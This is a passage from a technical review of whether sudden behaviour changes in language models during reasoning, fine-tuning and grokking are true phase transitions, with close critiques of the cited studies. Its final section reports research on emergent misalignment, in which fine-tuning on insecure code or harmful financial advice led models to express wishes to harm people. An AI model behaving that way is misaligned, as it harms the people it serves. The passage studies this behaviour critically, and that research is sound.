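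Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks, cut three models' responses at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the original final answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. They chose this threshold themselves rather than deriving it from the theorem, and the theorem did not predict where the jumps would occur. On the MATH benchmark, windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of responses from Llama, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5.

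Responses with a window were less accurate on every benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points. This may be partly because those questions were harder. An answer's probability can jump by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 beforehand, which should be rare on questions that a model answers reliably. Comparing responses to the same question with and without a window would show whether windows are associated with mistakes when difficulty is held constant.

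### Locating a fragile decision

For the simplified head, the tipping formula gives the direction and length of the shortest change in the average c that brings m to zero. The change lies along B − D, which is the sensitivity of m to c. After two copies of B in the example, its length is 0.009/0.502, or 0.018, about 2.5 per cent of the length of c.

In a full model, x can serve as a warning signal that takes only a few dot products to compute for each new token. The user has to choose example phrases for the good and bad outputs in advance, so x cannot detect a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The quantity x also suggests that D − B is a fragile direction in activation space. One could test this by pushing the activations along D − B and comparing the effect with that of an equally long push along the gradient of a relevant logit difference.

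The truncation experiment instead locates a decision in the text. It requires no access to activations and no theory of attention, only a model that can continue a given opening. The experimenter has to generate many new endings for every response, and gets the result only after the response is complete. But the experiment identifies the few tokens at which the outcome was still open, which would be the most useful positions for computing the gradient and looking for the direction that flips the choice.

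## Sudden changes during training and fine-tuning

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, but the network's behaviour can change greatly within a few of them. A model may answer at random for thousands of steps and then suddenly get nearly everything right, or begin to give harmful advice. Researchers often call such a jump a phase transition and treat the training step as the control parameter. But gradual learning can also produce a jump when the score has a threshold, when the softmax turns a steady change in the logits into a rapid change in probability, or when the training data or the test questions change.

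### Scores with a threshold

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only fully correct answers count, the score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.001 to 0.03, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts the score to 0.35. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. According to Hong and Hong, most of the performance curves became smooth when the three researchers replotted them with continuous scores, although the researchers accepted that some jumps could be real.

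Hong and Hong therefore used continuous measures for their small Shakespeare model, which writes one character at a time. They divided its output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each, meaning those found in the training text. Their main order parameter is the variance of this count divided by its mean. The ratio is 1 for rare, independent events and lower for evenly spaced ones. During training, it fell below 1 for correct words, while the same ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. Several measures changed together between epochs 230 and 250, while the loss fell smoothly, and they took this as evidence of a real reorganisation.

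Words that are correct or incorrect independently of each other would show the same reversal. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The variance-to-mean ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones, so as the model improves, it falls for correct words and rises for incorrect ones. In this null model, the other main measure, the distance from a Poisson distribution, also depends only on p, so the agreement between the two measures is weak evidence for a collective change. "Correct" is also a pass-or-fail label, because a three-letter word counts as correct only if all three letters are right. Hong and Hong trained only one size of network, so they could not test whether the change sharpens with size.

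### Near-synonyms and the softmax curve

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fine-tuned five language models, with 70 to 410 million weights, on ten sentences whose correct next word has a close synonym. One sentence is "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet", where the correct next word is "longing" and its main rival is "yearning". The loss falls whenever "longing" becomes more likely, even if "yearning" stays ahead, so the loss alone does not show whether the model has switched to preferring "longing".

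Their order parameter takes the similarity between words into account. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i, and let Gᵢg and Gᵢc be the cosine similarities between its embedding and those of the correct token g and the rival c. Then

Φ = Σ pᵢ(Gᵢg² − Gᵢc²)

A likely token raises Φ if its embedding is closer to the correct word than to the rival. Taking the two rivals out of the sum gives

Φ = (p_g − p_c)(1 − G²) + drag

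where G is the overlap between the two rivals and the drag is the sum over all other tokens. The first term is the signal. For "longing" and "yearning" in SmolLM-360M, a model with 360 million weights, the overlap is 0.85, so the factor 1 − G² is only 0.28. Increasing the lead of "longing" by 0.1 raises the signal by 0.028. For "purpose" and "meaning", with an overlap of 0.30, the factor is 0.91.

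Φ can be negative even when the model gives the correct word a higher probability than its rival. In Pythia-70M, Φ for "terror" against "fear" ended at −0.116, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni count this as a failure because the drag had worsened to −0.177. The signal was therefore +0.061. With an overlap of 0.466, this corresponds to a lead of 0.078 for "terror", which is equal to its entire probability. "Fear" had almost no probability left, so the model already ranked the two words correctly. The drag came from other words, probably relatives of "terror" such as "terrorism".

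When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni trained all the weights of SmolLM-360M, Φ for "longing" hardly moved until the ninth step and then jumped by 0.69 in a single step. For "purpose" it rose gradually. Pairs with a larger overlap generally had sharper jumps. This suggested spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the embeddings of two nearly equivalent words would suddenly separate.

That explanation requires the embeddings to move. To test it, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni used LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to some layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the embeddings frozen, four of eight sentences still jumped in Pythia-70M, and all ten did in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so a change in the embeddings cannot have caused these jumps. The jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium, but that may be because LoRA learns more slowly. SmolLM-360M needs a learning rate about 35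 times as high with LoRA to reach the same threshold. Even when all its weights were free to change, the overlaps moved by less than 0.0002 in 50 steps.

Freezing the embeddings does not rule out a sudden change in the attention layers, which LoRA still trains. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni argue that the only discontinuity is in the softmax, because the gap between the scores of "longing" and "yearning" rose by just 0.009 at the jump. But a rise of 0.009 in a token's logit changes its probability by at most about 0.002. The reported rise from 0.5 to 0.95 requires the token's log-odds against all other tokens to increase by 2.9. They calculated the gap from embeddings rescaled to length 1, so it is not the actual logit difference. They would need to record that difference to show that the logits moved smoothly. The reported Φ also needs checking, because it reaches 0.95 for "longing", while the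 formula gives 0.28 when all the probability is on that word and at most 0.53 for any distribution.

The effect of the learning rate is better evidence for the softmax explanation. In SmolLM-360M, "purpose" rose gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. A higher learning rate makes each training step larger, so the model crosses the steep part of a smooth curve in fewer steps, which can turn a gradual rise into a jump.

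Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also predicted the lowest learning rate at which LoRA makes the correct word win in a new model. They had measured this critical rate in three models with crowded embeddings, where even random pairs of tokens tend to overlap, and found that the standard learning rate was on average 1.70 times the critical one. GPT-Neo-125M also has crowded embeddings, but they had not used it in the fit. They divided its standard rate of 0.0001 by 1.70 to predict a critical rate of 0.000059. They then measured the critical rate by sweeping learning rates and got 0.000060, so the prediction was off by 2.1 per cent.

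This precision was probably partly luck. The ratios for the three models were 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83, and predicting each from the average of the other two gives an error of 27 per cent for one model and more than a factor of two for the others. The overlap between the synonyms cancels out of the predicted rate, which is just the standard rate divided by 1.70. But the crowding of the embeddings did matter. Using the average ratio for the two Pythia models, whose embeddings are sparse, would have given a rate six times too low. Symmetry breaking fails as an explanation, but the study provides a rough rule for choosing a learning rate.

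### Grokking as a finite-size transition

Grokking, the jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training data, is the strongest candidate for a phase transition during training. Theory gives some reason to expect a transition, as it does at random initialisation. Rubin and colleagues derived one for a class of two-layer networks in a mean-field limit. The standard task is addition modulo p, which Truong used in weight-decay experiments. It also has a natural size, p, which researchers can vary without changing the network's hidden layers.

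In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used p as the system size because the answers lie on a circle of p points. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all possible sums. For each p, they recorded the epoch at which each run reached 50 per cent accuracy on the other half, then divided the spread of these epochs by their average. Finite-size scaling predicts that this relative spread shrinks as p^(−1/ν). They had predicted ν = 1.444, so doubling p should reduce the relative spread by a factor of about 1.6.

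A direct fit over seven moduli gave ν = 1.40. Chen and colleagues also tested for data collapse in 350 confirmation runs. They stretched the time axis for each p by p^(1/ν) and looked for the ν that best aligned the curves. The best value was 1.50 for the average accuracy curves and 1.39 for the distribution of transition epochs, both within 4 per cent of the prediction. This is good agreement, but the best value of ν does not show whether the collapsed curves agree within their statistical error.

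Ordinary averaging could also narrow the spread. The number of training sums grows as p². If the timing depended on an average over that many independent contributions, the spread would fall as 1/p, giving ν = 1. An average over only p independent contributions would give ν = 2. The measured values of ν lie between these two. Repeating the measurement on a task that the network learns gradually would show how much of the narrowing is specific to grokking.

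The prediction itself comes from renormalisation, a method that merges neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and tracks how the couplings between them change. Neurons have no fixed positions, so Chen and colleagues arranged them on a line, with strongly coupled neurons close together. They merged neighbours in pairs and fitted a matrix that converts the average couplings before merging into those after it. One eigenvalue has size 1.616, which gives

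ν = log 2/log 1.616 = 1.444

The fit uses 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but it weights a few near the centre so heavily that the effective sample size is only about 2.3. This is fewer than the three numbers fitted for each row of the matrix, so giving the predicted exponent to four digits overstates its precision.

Four other exponents agreed with direct measurements to within 10 per cent. In three of these measurements, the distance from the critical epoch changes by only a factor of about three, which is a short range for identifying a power law. Chen and colleagues caution that separate training runs are not samples from thermal equilibrium.

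Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, had already used p as the size, but their control parameter was the fraction of sums in the training data. They trained a transformer and took the ratio of the variance of its hidden activations along the five strongest directions to the variance along the rest. Their order parameter was the logarithm of this ratio. For 13 primes, with 50 runs in each condition, the curves of a quantity like the Binder cumulant crossed near a fraction of 0.39. In a closer study of six primes up to 397, they crossed near 0.418, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

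The variance between runs also peaked, and the peak grew with p. In the closer study, a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off. Assuming the comparison used one peak per prime, the power law's squared error was about a sixteenth of the other curve's. Bi and colleagues tested only one form of levelling off, and the shift in the crossing from 0.39 to 0.418 suggests that the crossing may still depend on size. They also could not tell whether the transition is continuous or first-order. The cumulant developed the deep minimum expected of a first-order transition, but the runs did not separate into two groups. The exponents in Chen and colleagues are based on the assumption that the transition is continuous, whereas Rubin and colleagues derived a first-order transition.

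Another proposed signature of grokking is less consistent. Two papers from April 2026 calculate an effective dimension from how the largest bursts in a network's gradients grow with the network's size. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), the dimension falls from 1.12 to 0.92 during grokking and stays above 1 in networks that never generalise. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), it rises through 1 to about 1.20 during grokking, so the two papers give opposite meanings to a value above 1.

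### Dataset size as system size

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, use the number of training examples as the system size. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and randomly disabled neurons, with separate rates for training and testing. At low rates, the test loss fell as a power of the number of examples, a phase they call "eumentia". When they disabled few neurons in training but many in testing, more data raised the loss ("dementia"). When they disabled too many in training, the network could not learn and extra data made almost no difference ("amentia").

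The loss curves for different N cross at the boundary between eumentia and dementia. With 10 per cent of neurons disabled in training, they cross when about 60 per cent are disabled in testing. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a transition like the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in two-dimensional magnets, near which the correlation length grows faster than any power law. In their version, the loss depends only on

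(r − r_c)(log N)^(1/σ)

where r is the share of neurons disabled in testing and r_c is its critical value. The fitted σ was between 0.8 and 1.1, while the standard theory gives 0.5.

A smooth change in the power-law exponent would produce the same formula. Suppose the loss is CN^α and α passes steadily through zero at r_c, so that α ≈ k(r − r_c). The loss is then C exp(k(r − r_c) log N), which is the same formula with σ = 1, close to the fitted values. The loss curves for different N all cross at r_c, where α = 0, and nothing diverges there.

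The collapse is also poor. Its reduced chi-squared, which should be near 1 for a good fit, ranged from 26.6 to 188. An ordinary power-law transition fitted about equally well, with values from 27.4 to 185. The two fits are hard to tell apart because N varied only from 10,000 to 60,000. Over this range, with 10 per cent of neurons disabled in training, the transition narrows by about 20 per cent under both fits. The three kinds of behaviour appeared in networks of several widths and depths, but the evidence for a sharp boundary between them is much weaker than it is in grokking.

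### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model's answers to unrelated questions began to express a wish to harm people. Turner and colleagues (2025) later reported that such a change coincides with a phase transition inside the model.

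Turner and colleagues simplified the problem by training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes one weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors. They could then follow the direction of those vectors step by step. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the model learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training, and that the transition appeared in several model families and sizes. Their main measure compares a vector's path over the five steps before a checkpoint with its path over the five steps after. If both displacements are measured from the checkpoint, their cosine similarity is −1 for a straight path and 0 for a right-angled turn, so a sharp turn appears as a peak.

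In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Using 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer, they trained the model on the harmful answers, then the safe ones, then the harmful ones again. They repeated the experiment starting with the safe answers. One version used a rank-1 adapter and another used a rank-32 adapter. At regular checkpoints, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A second language model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

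Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic finding that harmful data makes the model misaligned. The rank-1 adapter's path had a sharp peak near step 200 in the first phase, but not in later phases, and the peak did not match the change in behaviour. The path had further peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so a sharp turn in the adapter is not specific to misalignment.

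In Rao and colleagues' most surprising early result, forty examples from the safe dataset seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on harmful answers did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length explains much of the apparently rapid and lasting recovery, but not the original misalignment.

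The replication weakens the claim that the internal transition is general, but it does not refute the original observation. Rao and colleagues tested one model and mainly one subject. They also compare the peak in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run, although the two runs could change at different times. A delay between the peak and the change in behaviour would not be surprising either. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found the behaviour changed well after the gradient's size peaked. A stronger test would fix the expected delay in advance and check it in new runs. To establish a phase transition in the physical sense, the test would also have to show that the turn becomes sharper as some measure of size increases.

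The choice of questions affects how large the change appears. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers. The misalignment rate was about 20 per cent on these questions, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Rao and colleagues used a similar set of eight. A model can therefore seem to become much more misaligned if the questions change between two evaluations.

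In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the insecure content from the general effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs. Rao and colleagues found misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, but they trained it on financial advice instead of code, so the two results do not conflict.

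Misalignment appeared late in training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference in alignment. This supports stopping training early, but it does not show that the change was sudden, because significance is another threshold. With more answers per checkpoint, a gradually growing difference would become significant sooner, and misalignment would appear to start earlier.
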